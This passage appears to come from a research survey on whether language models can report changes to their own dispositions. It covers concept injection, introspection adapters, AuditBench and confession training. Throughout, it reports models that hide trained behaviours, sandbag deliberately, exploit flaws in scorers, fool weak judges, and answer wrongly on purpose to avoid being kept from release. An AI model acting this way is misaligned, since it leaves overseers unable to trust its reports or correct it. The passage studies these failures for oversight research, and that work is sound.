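Vaugrante and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.79, and Blandfort and Pawar found correlations near zero. These results may be compatible, because the first study compared different models after a large, general change, while the second compared different conditions within one model.

In an invented example, a model withdraws correct warnings in 2% of disputes about vitamins, 4% about antibiotics and 6% about painkillers, and predicts 1% for all three. After harmful fine-tuning, the real rates rise to 30%, 40% and 50%, and the model predicts 35% for all three. The predictions show that the new version is much worse, but not which topic is riskiest for either version, so Blandfort and Pawar's test would give both a correlation of zero.

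Whether a model can report a change probably also depends on the kind of change. Models learn from text full of harmful characters, so a model that has come to resemble one already has the words to describe itself. The change in the pharmacy example is narrow. A model that gives in to 22 of every 100 customers who dispute a warning, instead of 4, may be as polite and careful as before in everything else, and might still call itself harmless.

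Plunkett and colleagues' result fits this explanation less well, since their models reported specific preferences within a single kind of choice. But those preferences were strong, and the models had just been trained on 50 examples of that exact choice. Training includes no such examples for a side effect that nobody intended.

### When the tendency gets in the way of the report

Agarwal (2026) found in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* that training can make a model worse at describing what it has learned. He fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on recipes in which a program had replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with other ingredients. On 100 new dishes, the share of ingredient lists without any of the five rose from 4% to about 90%. He then asked the original and fine-tuned models which ingredients they would avoid that a traditional chef would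 use. The original model named 0.48 of the five on average, and the fine-tuned model named 0.16. Reinforcement learning produced the same avoidance and lowered the average to 0.07.

To report this tendency, the model has to write the words it has learned to leave out. It also became less likely to write them when asked about other cooks. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would put in a dish, the original model named at least one of the five ingredients 93% of the time, and the fine-tuned model only 36%.

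Agarwal argues that the model could still access the information, because its statements about which ingredients it would use matched its later behaviour 87.8% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because garlic was missing from only 19% of the dishes it is based on, which doesn't fit a model that leaves out all five ingredients nine times in ten.

Similarly, if the pharmacy's model has become more likely to agree with customers, it may also be more likely to reassure the pharmacist.

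### Inspection, or part of the same shift

A harmful model that rates itself as harmful may have some way of examining its own tendencies. Alternatively, training may have changed its behaviour and its self-description together, without either depending on the other. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out the second explanation. They point out that the ratings also changed with behaviour during the repair, but the same pattern would appear if training had partly reversed a joint shift.

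Bozoukov and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces self-awareness. They used adapters, small sets of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the model's own weights alone. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, changes the output h of one layer of the model to

h = Wx + c(a·x)b

where x is the layer's input, W its original weights and c a fixed constant. Training adjusts only the two lists of numbers a and b. The adapter works out a single number, a·x, from the input and adds that much of the fixed pattern b to the output. In a layer with 5,000 numbers going in and 5,000 coming out, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

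One such adapter was enough to produce self-aware answers. Bozoukov and colleagues classified 100% of the model's answers about itself as self-aware after the training on lotteries, 85% after the training on insecure code, and 66% and 56% for the two secret words in the word game. Adapters with far more numbers, spread over all layers, reached 100%, 82%, 72% and 68%, in the same order. A steering vector, a fixed pattern that researchers add to the activations whatever the text is about, did as well as the small adapter, with 100%, 87%, 66% and 61%.

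A steering vector is too simple to perform introspection. It pushes the model in the same direction whether the model is choosing a lottery or describing itself. If that direction means something like "risk", the model will pick the risky lottery and also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. The vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and using one in the other's setting produced self-aware answers only 10% to 22% of the time. So the training does not seem to give the model a general ability to introspect.

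This doesn't rule out inspection. The original model might already be able to examine its tendencies, and the vector would then only need to add a new one for it to detect. But in that case the model's reports should follow its behaviour, whichever training examples caused that behaviour.

Models' self-reports do not always match how training has changed their behavior. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples, then gave each resulting model descriptions of two AI systems, one safe and one harmful. Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports said they resembled the harmful system in 96% to 100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the safe system every time. Yet when the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each question, the models trained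 on bad legal and security advice gave harmful answers to 92% and 97% of the questions, respectively, compared with 87% to 93% for the models that said they resembled the harmful system. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, showed the same split less sharply.

Self-ratings can also change when behaviour barely changes. In another experiment, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned the model first on 600 examples in which an assistant claims to be conscious, and then on the harmful advice. This model rated itself as more misaligned than a model fine-tuned only on the harmful advice, but its answers were hardly any more harmful.

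Weckauff and colleagues also compared the activation pattern that separates harmful answers from harmless ones with the pattern that separates bad self-ratings from good ones. The two patterns were almost unrelated in every model, as one would expect if training can shift behaviour and self-description separately. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and the patterns might differ partly because they come from different kinds of text.

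Changing a model's self-description can also change its behaviour. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4.1 that became misaligned after fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences. When the researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on that version's statements about itself, the original became misaligned too, at slightly higher rates than the first model. Statements from the original model had no similar effect. The researchers note that the transfer may be subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from text that doesn't mention them.

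The idea that training shifted both the models' behaviour and their self-descriptions, to different degrees, fits these results better than the idea that the models inspected themselves. The reports can still be useful signs of a change even if they don't come from inspection. Even the Qwen models that always chose the safe description rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 is fully misaligned, compared with 0.04 for the original model. A developer could have seen the change by comparing these ratings with the original's, but would have missed it by asking only which system the models resembled.

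## Can a model notice interference while it runs?

A model might notice interference that begins mid-conversation more easily than a lasting change to its weights. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested for this ability by altering the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asking whether they noticed anything.

### How concept injection works

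His method, concept injection, starts with a pattern of activations that stands for a known concept. To get the pattern for "bread", he asked the model "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations in one layer just before it answered. He then subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words in place of "bread". This left a list of numbers, the vector v, that represents what is particular to bread. He made vectors this way for 50 randomly chosen words.

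In a new conversation, he added the vector to the activations h of the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

If the strength α is too low, the model usually notices nothing, and if it is too high, the model writes about little except bread or produces garbled text. The layer also matters. For Claude Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model.

The researcher first tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. He then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model answers. Control trials use the same conversation with no injection. Without them, a model that always claimed to notice something would get a perfect score.

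Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both released in 2025, succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 control trials, the released Claude models never claimed to detect anything.

The failures show why it matters whether the model reports an injection before or after writing the injected word. With "ocean" injected, the model once denied having any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. With "amphitheaters", it denied the injection, wrote the word where it made no sense, and then corrected itself. By then, it could have inferred the injection from its own text, as any reader could.

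Opus 4.1 also did much worse when nobody told it what to look for. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without, and only 2 of 50 answers hinted at the injected concept. The pharmacist would have no reason to explain concept injection to her model before asking how it was doing.

### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness if its description of an internal state meets four criteria. The first is accuracy. The second is grounding, which means the description would have been different if the state had been different. If a model calls itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, only because it was trained to, its description is accurate but not grounded.

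The third criterion, internality, requires the state to influence the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written. If a model's last three sentences all mention bread, it can infer from them that something is pushing it towards bread, but that inference requires no privileged access.

The fourth, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as it normally would, and the stimulation supplies the last word. The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, yet the model registered nothing about its own state before it finished the sentence. Lindsey requires the model to represent its state as a state, for example as "a thought about love", before or while reporting it.

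Concept injection tests grounding directly, because the researcher decides whether the state is there. The yes-or-no question is meant to test the fourth criterion, metacognitive representation. Pushing the model towards the word "bread" does not in itself produce a "yes", so the model seems to need an extra step, recognising that something is out of place. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer is no. Lindsey acknowledges that this evidence for the fourth criterion is only indirect, and much of the later dispute is about the extra step.

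### A word put in the model's mouth

In another experiment, Lindsey tested whether models use their internal states without being asked to look for an injection. He showed a model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, then wrote a random word, such as "bread", into the conversation as its reply. He then asked whether it had meant to say that or it was an accident. Models usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

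He then repeated the conversation, but injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before it reached the planted word. This time Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for thinking of it. In one case it then retracted its explanation as too strange.

In control tests, injecting a different word did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the planted word, when the model was reading the question about its intentions. The injected pattern had to match the planted word and be there before it appeared. This suggests that the model checks the word against its earlier activations, which normally reflect what it was about to write, rather than only rereading the text and judging whether the word fits. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and also appeared, more weakly, in many of the other Claude models.

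A model's statement that it meant to do something is therefore better evidence than a guess, since it can draw on information that is not in the transcript. But the model could not tell where that information came from. It said it had meant to use a word that someone else had chosen, because they had also planted the matching pattern. It invented a reason for the choice, just as people did when they explained why they had chosen a photograph they had not chosen.

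Suppose the pharmacist asks her model whether it meant to withdraw the warning about ibuprofen. The updated weights would themselves have produced the activations that led to the withdrawal. If the model checks its intentions in the same way, it would probably answer yes and might add a medical reason. She couldn't tell from that answer whether the update caused the withdrawal.

Instructions can also put a concept into a model's activations. Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The pattern for the word was stronger than when he told them not to think about it, but even with that instruction it was often above its normal level. In Opus 4.1, the pattern faded by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on the text. A system prompt might therefore influence what a model later says it intended, but Lindsey did not test this.

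### Noticing without knowing what

Lindsey's success rate combines noticing an injection with naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, separated the two. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. There were no false alarms in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, although 30 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of almost 10%.

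Qwen gave a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers (74.8%) were "apple". Its wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept, such as "river" for "ocean". Lindsey had seen something similar when he injected random patterns with no known meaning. Opus 4.1 detected 9 in 100 of them, but there was no clear trend in the words it named.

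Lederman and Mahowald argue that models notice that something is unusual and then guess what it is. On this view, a model names the right concept because the ongoing injection makes it more likely to mention that concept. When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones, which appeared after about 12 words.

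Some of the reports were not detection. When Lederman and Mahowald asked an injected model whether *another* model had received an injection, at many layers it said yes as often as when asked about itself. At one layer where the two rates differed, Qwen still claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the original question more often than to any of these, so some effect remained, but a detection rate of 53.9% overstates it.

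### An injection or an odd prompt

A model that notices only that something is unusual might react to an odd prompt as it does to an injection. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding a third kind of trial, in which they injected nothing but began the prompt with an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X". Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, often reported the odd prompt as an injected thought.

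The models may have made that mistake because the question gave them no other way to report something odd. So the researchers let them choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no interference. Llama did little better than chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "no interference". Google's Gemma 3 27B also failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart.

Lindsey had addressed a related worry, that the model experiences an injection as if it were text it was reading. He injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. All the Claude models performed both tasks well above chance, so the injection had not overwritten what they read. But this shows only that a model can retrieve the word and the sentence when asked for each, not that it can tell what caused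 something unusual.

Singh and colleagues could not run their test on Lindsey's models, because outsiders cannot alter Claude's activations. Opus 4.1 might have passed. But they argue that passing would not show that a model meets the fourth criterion. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size would also detect many injections, and nobody would say it represents its own states.

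A general alarm might still be useful to the pharmacist if it rang rarely. But customers send strange messages all the time, and an alarm that rings the same way for strange messages and tampering would not help her much.

### When the signal does not reach the answer

Other studies found that models can carry information about an injection and still deny that it happened. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, and stopped before asking about the injection. Models store intermediate results from earlier text to avoid recomputing them, and the injection changed those stored results.

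Given a plain description of the experiment, the model had a 0.3% probability of answering "yes" after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one, so the document did not simply encourage the model to say yes.

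The researchers also translated the activations in each layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% near layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. The model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. It almost always recognised "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

This does not mean that the right prompt would make a model's self-reports reliable. The same document reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. Injections also shifted Qwen's answers by up to 25.8 percentage points on some factual questions it was unsure about, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so part of the effect may be general confusion.

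In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (August 2026), Ferrara tested eight models with up to 15 billion weights and found no ability to notice interference. He gave them ordinary test questions, blanked, scaled, replaced or added noise to part of their activations, and asked them whether anything had changed. He scored the answers by the probability that a model reports change more strongly for an altered run than for an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across 11,216 pairs of runs on two of the models, the score was 0.5007. He tested the other models on far fewer questions.

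A simple classifier that read the activations could nevertheless tell altered runs from unaltered ones 95.8% of the time in one model and 75.0% in another. One of Ferrara's models always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower after an alteration, and this difference distinguished the two kinds of run with a score of 0.647.

Ferrara's result does not contradict the positive ones, because his models were smaller, many of his alterations did not stand for any concept, and he required answers in a fixed format. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that a rigid answer format also suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B, but not in the much larger Qwen3-235B. This finding and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results suggest that a model's "no" is very weak evidence that nobody has interfered with it.

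### How detection works inside one model

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection in Gemma 3 27B to two groups of internal features. One group, called gates, pushes the model to answer "No" by default. The other contains hundreds of thousands of features that each respond weakly to certain kinds of disturbance. An injection activates some of these features, which turn the gates down. If the gates are turned down far enough, the model can answer "Yes". Resetting the gates to their level without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

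This explains why detection is so uneven. In one set of trials the model detected "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" never, and the gates stayed more active for the concepts it tended to miss. Features that promote "yes" played no measurable part, which counts against the idea that injections merely push the model towards "yes". But a default answer that enough disturbance can switch off is close to the simple rule that Singh and colleagues describe, and it does not show that the model represents its own states as states.

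The ability to detect injections came from later training. Before that training, Gemma claimed an injection in 42.3% of control trials, about as often as in trials with a real one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, false alarms fell to almost zero after training on pairs of better and worse answers. That training may also make models too reluctant to report what they detect. In a version of Gemma that had lost its tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that models learn to deny having any thoughts.

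Direct training raises detection further. Rivera and Africa (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to report injections, and Singh and colleagues give its detection rate as 95.5%, with no false alarms. It named 71.2% of concepts that were not in its training. But although the model could detect injected concepts, the training did not make it resist their influence and weakened its refusals.

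### From a disturbance to a lasting change

An injection is a sudden addition that does not fit the conversation, whereas a changed disposition does not begin partway through, because the new weights produce every activation from the first word. When the pharmacy's model gives in to a customer, nothing foreign has entered its activations. If the account in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* is right, the weak disturbance features may have nothing to respond to, and the weight update may have altered those features too.

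The difference is not absolute. Bozoukov and colleagues showed that a fixed vector can reproduce some of the effects of fine-tuning, and a vector that is always present resembles an injection that never stops. The Gemma study created such a case for another purpose, by training a permanent vector that raised the detection of other injections by about 75 percentage points. On control trials, the model with this vector still said that it detected no injected thought. Training had taught it to give that answer, so the case proves little, but it shows that a permanent addition can go unreported.

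There is also evidence that models cannot tell fine-tuning from injection. In some trials, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told Qwen that they might have fine-tuned its weights to favour a concept, when they had only injected one. With the document about introspection, Qwen's accuracy was 84%, compared with 70% when they described the injection truthfully. Qwen was therefore confirming fine-tuning that had never happened. If the pharmacist's model said that an update had changed it, she could not rule out a passing disturbance or, given Singh and colleagues' results, an odd message from a customer.

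Lindsey tested mostly single words, and leaves open whether models could notice injected preferences or behavioural tendencies. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* that when training changes a model's preferences, its behaviour can change well before its self-reports do. They trained Qwen3-32B on the choices of invented characters, as Plunkett and colleagues had done with GPT-4o. Early in training, the correlation between the model's choices and the intended preferences was already 0.82, but the correlation between its descriptions of its preferences and its choices was only 0.25. With more training on choices alone, the second correlation rose to 0.83. A developer who stopped training at the earlier point would release a model that acted on its new preferences but could not describe them accurately.

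## Training models to report on themselves

Plunkett and colleagues found that models described their preferences more accurately after being trained on correct descriptions. A developer might therefore train a model to report its own tendencies instead of relying on the ability it already has. How much this can help depends on why the model's reports are wrong.

A self-report can fail in three ways. The model may have no usable information about the tendency. It may have the information but not use it in its answer, as when Qwen's inner layers pointed to "yes" after an injection and the model still answered "no". Or it may report a tendency it does not have. Training can bring out information a model already has, but it cannot supply information that is missing. It may also make the third failure more common, because a model that has practised confessing may also confess to tendencies it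 does not have.

### Introspection adapters

*Introspection Adapters*, published in April 2026, describes fine-tuning hundreds of copies of one model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to give each a different known behaviour. One copy mentions tidal pools whatever the subject, another always picks the cheapest home, and another plays down fire risks. The researchers then train a single adapter, a set of extra weights, to work with all the copies. With the adapter attached, each copy should describe its own behaviour when asked whether it has unusual habits.

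Training adjusts the adapter A to make this loss as small as possible:

L(A) = − average of log p(y | x, M + Δᵢ + A)

M is the original model's weights, and Δᵢ is the change that gave copy i its behaviour. x is the question, and y is a correct answer, such as "I downplay fire risks to cause harm". The loss is averaged over copies and questions, and depends on p, the probability that the copy gives this answer with the adapter attached. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

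Only A changes during this training. The copies get similar questions, so the adapter cannot do well by learning one stock answer and has to make the answer depend on Δᵢ. The researchers also removed explicit mentions of the behaviour from many of the examples used to create the copies, since a copy that had read a description of its behaviour could simply repeat the description.

After this stage, the adapter still invents many behaviours, so a second stage discourages this. The researchers set aside a tenth of the copies, had the adapter describe them, and had another model score each description from 1 to 10. If a copy deliberately underperforms (sandbags) at number theory, the description "I sandbag on math problems" scores 7, while a bland remark about trying to be helpful scores 3. The researchers then paired descriptions that scored at least 7 with descriptions that scored at least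 2 points lower. Some pairs matched the true description with one of an unrelated behaviour, which resembles an invented report. Direct preference optimization then trains the adapter on these pairs, making the better description more probable relative to the worse one.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had used the same kind of loss on a narrower range of behaviours. Each copy brought up a hidden topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message contained a secret code. With the adapter, copies of one small Qwen model scored 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5 for their answers about the topic. Without it, they scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. This looks like privileged access, at least for the model and adapter together, because an outsider without the code could learn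 almost nothing from the copies' ordinary answers.

The ability did not carry over to other kinds of change. When the copies had learned a news story instead of a hidden topic, the same adapter scored 1.25, barely above the 1.00 they scored without it. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the secret code, and it got none of 100 codes right. They suspect that working out what triggers a behaviour is harder than working out the behaviour, because the model would have to work backwards from recognising the code to stating it. A report that leaves out the conditions can mislead. If the pharmacist learned that her model withdraws warnings, but not that it does so when customers dispute them, she might test it without disputing any warnings and find nothing wrong. A meaningful condition such as a dispute may be easier to report than an arbitrary code, though. Some of the copies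 in *Introspection Adapters* misbehaved only on certain tasks, for example by adding errors when asked to fix spelling.

### What the adapters brought out

The newer adapter's main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. The adapter's lead is modest, and all these figures are higher than they would be if the agent had only one guess.

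Another test used a model with 52 habits, all of which exploited flaws in the program that scores its answers. Asked 100 general questions, the model reported 2 of the habits without the adapter and 16 with it, including one it had picked up without direct training. It never stated the aim behind them. The adapter had been trained to report one behaviour per model and did not connect the habits, though an auditor might work out the aim from 16 examples.

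The adapter was weaker at reporting behaviours that the original model already had. The researchers tested this with two behaviours that the models never disclosed when asked directly. With the adapter, 22% to 26% of answers reported the behaviour when fine-tuning added it after the adapter's training, but only 8% to 10% did when the original model had it throughout that training. This is probably because every copy then shares the behaviour, so mentioning it never helps the adapter distinguish between copies.

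This weakness matters less to the pharmacist, who wants to know what has changed. The adapter is trained on many copies of one original model, which gives it something like the baseline that a model normally lacks. It therefore works only on versions derived from that original. Attaching it also requires access to the weights. Her case also differs from the experiments in that most of the implanted behaviours were new to the model, whereas the pharmacy's update strengthened a tendency that the old version already had.

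The training examples strongly affect what the adapter can report. Using Qwen models and only the first stage of training, the researchers trained on seven kinds of behaviour instead of one. This raised the share of correct descriptions from 20.5% to 64.4% for new behaviours of the kinds used in training. On AuditBench the share rose only from 1.9% to 10.0%, and it stopped improving after five kinds. In another experiment, on Llama, the adapter's rate of reporting misaligned traits fell from 40.5% to 25.6% when the researchers added copies that played harmless experts to the training. They suspect that so many harmless examples biased the adapter against reporting harmful behaviour. If so, its answers partly reflect how common each kind of behaviour was in its training.

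With an adapter, larger models gave correct descriptions more often, from 37.7% of the time for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, models of every size stayed below 10%. A very small adapter, confined to one layer, achieved about 69% of the full adapter's performance, which suggests that much of the information was already in the model. In a copy that had learned to add a safety warning to every sentence, words connected with the warnings appeared in the middle layers even without the adapter, but faded before they could affect the answer. The adapter kept them strong enough to affect the answer.

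That pattern is more consistent with a model not reporting what it knows than with a model lacking the knowledge, but it does not show that the model examines itself. The abstract of the 2026 ICML version claims "faithful introspection", but the longer text leaves open whether the method produces introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense. Their definition requires knowledge that an outsider could not get from the training data.

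### Confessions

Unlike an introspection adapter, which describes a model's tendencies, a confession is about a single answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce one on request. After the model has answered, a message asks it to list the instructions and aims its answer should have met, say whether it met each one, and mention anything it was unsure about. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting a mistake does not change the main answer's score. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI used this procedure in a quarter of the training.

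*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that learns to fool the judge of its answers would not also learn to fool the judge of its confessions, because honesty is the easier way to score well on a confession. In its hypothetical example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of cheating on it successfully, so training favours cheating. If the confession judge is just as easy to fool, it accepts a false denial half the time. Training then favours a true admission if the judge accepts one more than half the time. The model can easily support an admission by pointing to the line of code where it cheated.

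In one experiment, OpenAI's researchers asked a model to write a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words, and deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge's accuracy on its answers fell during training. But the model's confessions, scored by the same weak judge, became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures. This is good evidence for the argument when a failure is easy to point out, but weaker evidence when recognising the failure takes expertise.

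Across its tests, OpenAI found that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers. Because that total includes answers in which the model did nothing wrong, the share of failures it did not confess to is higher. If it had broken its instructions in 20% of answers, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of those failures. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports a less flattering result, that the model confessed to its misbehaviour at least half the time in 11 of 12 evaluations.

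OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* gives the example of a model that makes up a fact and treats it as true, so it has nothing to confess. The finding is encouraging because it suggests that few missed confessions are deceptive, but a user who relies on the made-up fact is no better off.

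Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failure and less likely to say it was unsure. The exception was a test in which a model learned that a high score would prevent its release and got answers wrong on purpose. In this test, the model seemed to confess less often after training. When the researchers read the confessions, they found that in most of the cases where it seemed not to confess, it had admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why.

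A pharmacy chain could request a confession after every disputed warning and compare, before and after an update, how many times the model admits to withdrawing a correct one. Together, these reports on single answers would measure the model's tendency to back down. This would work only if the model treated withdrawing a correct warning as a failure. An update that made the model more agreeable might also lead it to treat withdrawal as good service, and its confessions would then miss the change. The chain could reduce this risk by stating in the system prompt that correct warnings must stand, which would give the model an explicit instruction to check its answers against when it confesses. Barak and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about but not to problems they did not know to ask about.

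They also hope that a model has an advantage when it confesses to its own answers, because it can still draw on the activations that produced them. They had not tested whether it confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's. Without that comparison, which is Nisbett and Wilson's test, a confession might be no better than a second model's review of the same conversation. In January 2026 they said they still hoped to try training on a larger scale.

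ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may become less reliable if developers use them to train away bad behaviour. Penalising a model for what it confesses can teach it either to behave better or to stop confessing.

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 examples in which an assistant says truthfully whether its last answer was correct. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted to secret goals given in its instructions, while the original model always denied them. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) instead trained models to send a report as they misbehave, without waiting to be asked. Far less hidden misbehaviour then went unnoticed in the paper's tests.

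Confessions and the method of Li and colleagues both change the weights that the model uses for its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that this could in theory make the work worse. It keeps the honest reporter in an adapter that is off while the model does its job, so the reporter cannot affect the model's behaviour. An introspection adapter has the same advantage, which matters because Blandfort and Pawar's models changed their behaviour while learning to predict it. But the report then comes from a slightly different model, and Goel and colleagues warn that their adapter could interfere with the change it is meant to describe.

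### What one report is worth

*Introspection Adapters* also tests two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of their answers claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% of answers from similar models that had other hidden behaviours but not this one.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model underperforms on purpose, asks it one question, and gets such a report. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

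(0.05 × 0.330) / (0.05 × 0.330 + 0.95 × 0.158) ≈ 0.10

If 50 of 1,000 models underperform on purpose, about 17 of those 50 give a report, but so do about 150 of the other 950. Only 1 report in 10 therefore comes from a model that underperforms on purpose. The absence of a report is even weaker evidence, lowering the probability that a model underperforms on purpose from 5% to 4%.

Asking the model again may add little evidence, because the same weights and the same adapter produce every answer. If the adapter mistakes some harmless feature of the model for a sign of underperformance, it can make the same mistake each time. Five reports of underperformance in a row would raise the probability from 5% to 68% only if each counted as independent evidence.

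More answers do give a better estimate of how often this particular model makes such reports. They do not show how much that rate varies between models that do not underperform. If s is the typical spread between those models, p their average rate and n the number of answers from each, the variance of the rates an auditor would observe is roughly

s² + p(1 − p)/n

Only the second part shrinks as n grows. With p at 15.8%, the chance error is about 3.6 percentage points for 100 answers and 0.4 for 10,000. Suppose, for illustration, that s is 10 points. A model that reports underperformance in 33% of its answers is then 17 points above the average, which is less than twice the usual spread, and asking more questions doesn't change that. If the rates follow a bell curve, about 4 in 100 innocent models would have a rate that high.

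*Introspection Adapters* acknowledges that its comparison group was small and that a broader one might make the 33% less remarkable, so the real spread is unknown. The group also included no ordinary, harmless models, and the two underperforming models may share some unrelated feature with the adapter's training examples. The reports usually got the details wrong too. They tended to describe a model that failed at certain questions unless the user supplied a password, which was the pattern in the training examples. The 10% figure comes from taking both rates at face value, so it could be too high or too low.

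### Telling the failures apart

Models can also invent traits without an adapter. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B about four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as promoting itself or making up citations. Llama admitted to each trait in 17.5% to 20% of 40 questions, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Some of these admissions may have been true, since ordinary models sometimes make up citations. But most of the adapter experiments also used Llama 3.3 70B, so some of the adapter's inventions may come from the model's own tendency to agree.

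Detail does not make a confession more credible. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that had learned from a harmless one and had no implanted behaviour. It still confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals, mostly about keeping users engaged and collecting data, and the question largely determined the details. The 14 models that did have an implanted behaviour confessed at rates that varied greatly with the behaviour and the wording of the question.

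The usual check for invented self-reports is to ask the same questions of models that lack the reported tendency. In the pharmacy case, the natural comparison is the old version. If both versions answer the pharmacist's question by saying that they withdraw more warnings, their answers are not evidence about the update.

A denial is harder to interpret, because a model can give the same answer whether it lacks the information or withholds it. Asking differently sometimes helps. Blandfort and Pawar had models choose which of two situations was more likely to make them misbehave, so that they did not have to state an incriminating rate. The correlation between the models' answers and their real behaviour rose from +0.04 to +0.22, which suggests that the direct question had failed to elicit some information, though it was probably information about AI assistants in general.

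An adapter can provide stronger evidence that a model has information it does not report. If the adapter brings out a correct description of a behaviour that direct questions did not, and does not give the same description for models without the behaviour, then the model already had the information. If the adapter fails, that is much weaker evidence that the information is missing. Goel and colleagues' topic adapter could not describe copies of a model that had learned a news story, but another adapter trained on news stories scored 4.22 out of 5 on such copies, so the information was there and the first adapter had not learned to report it.

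## How tests before release miss a changed disposition

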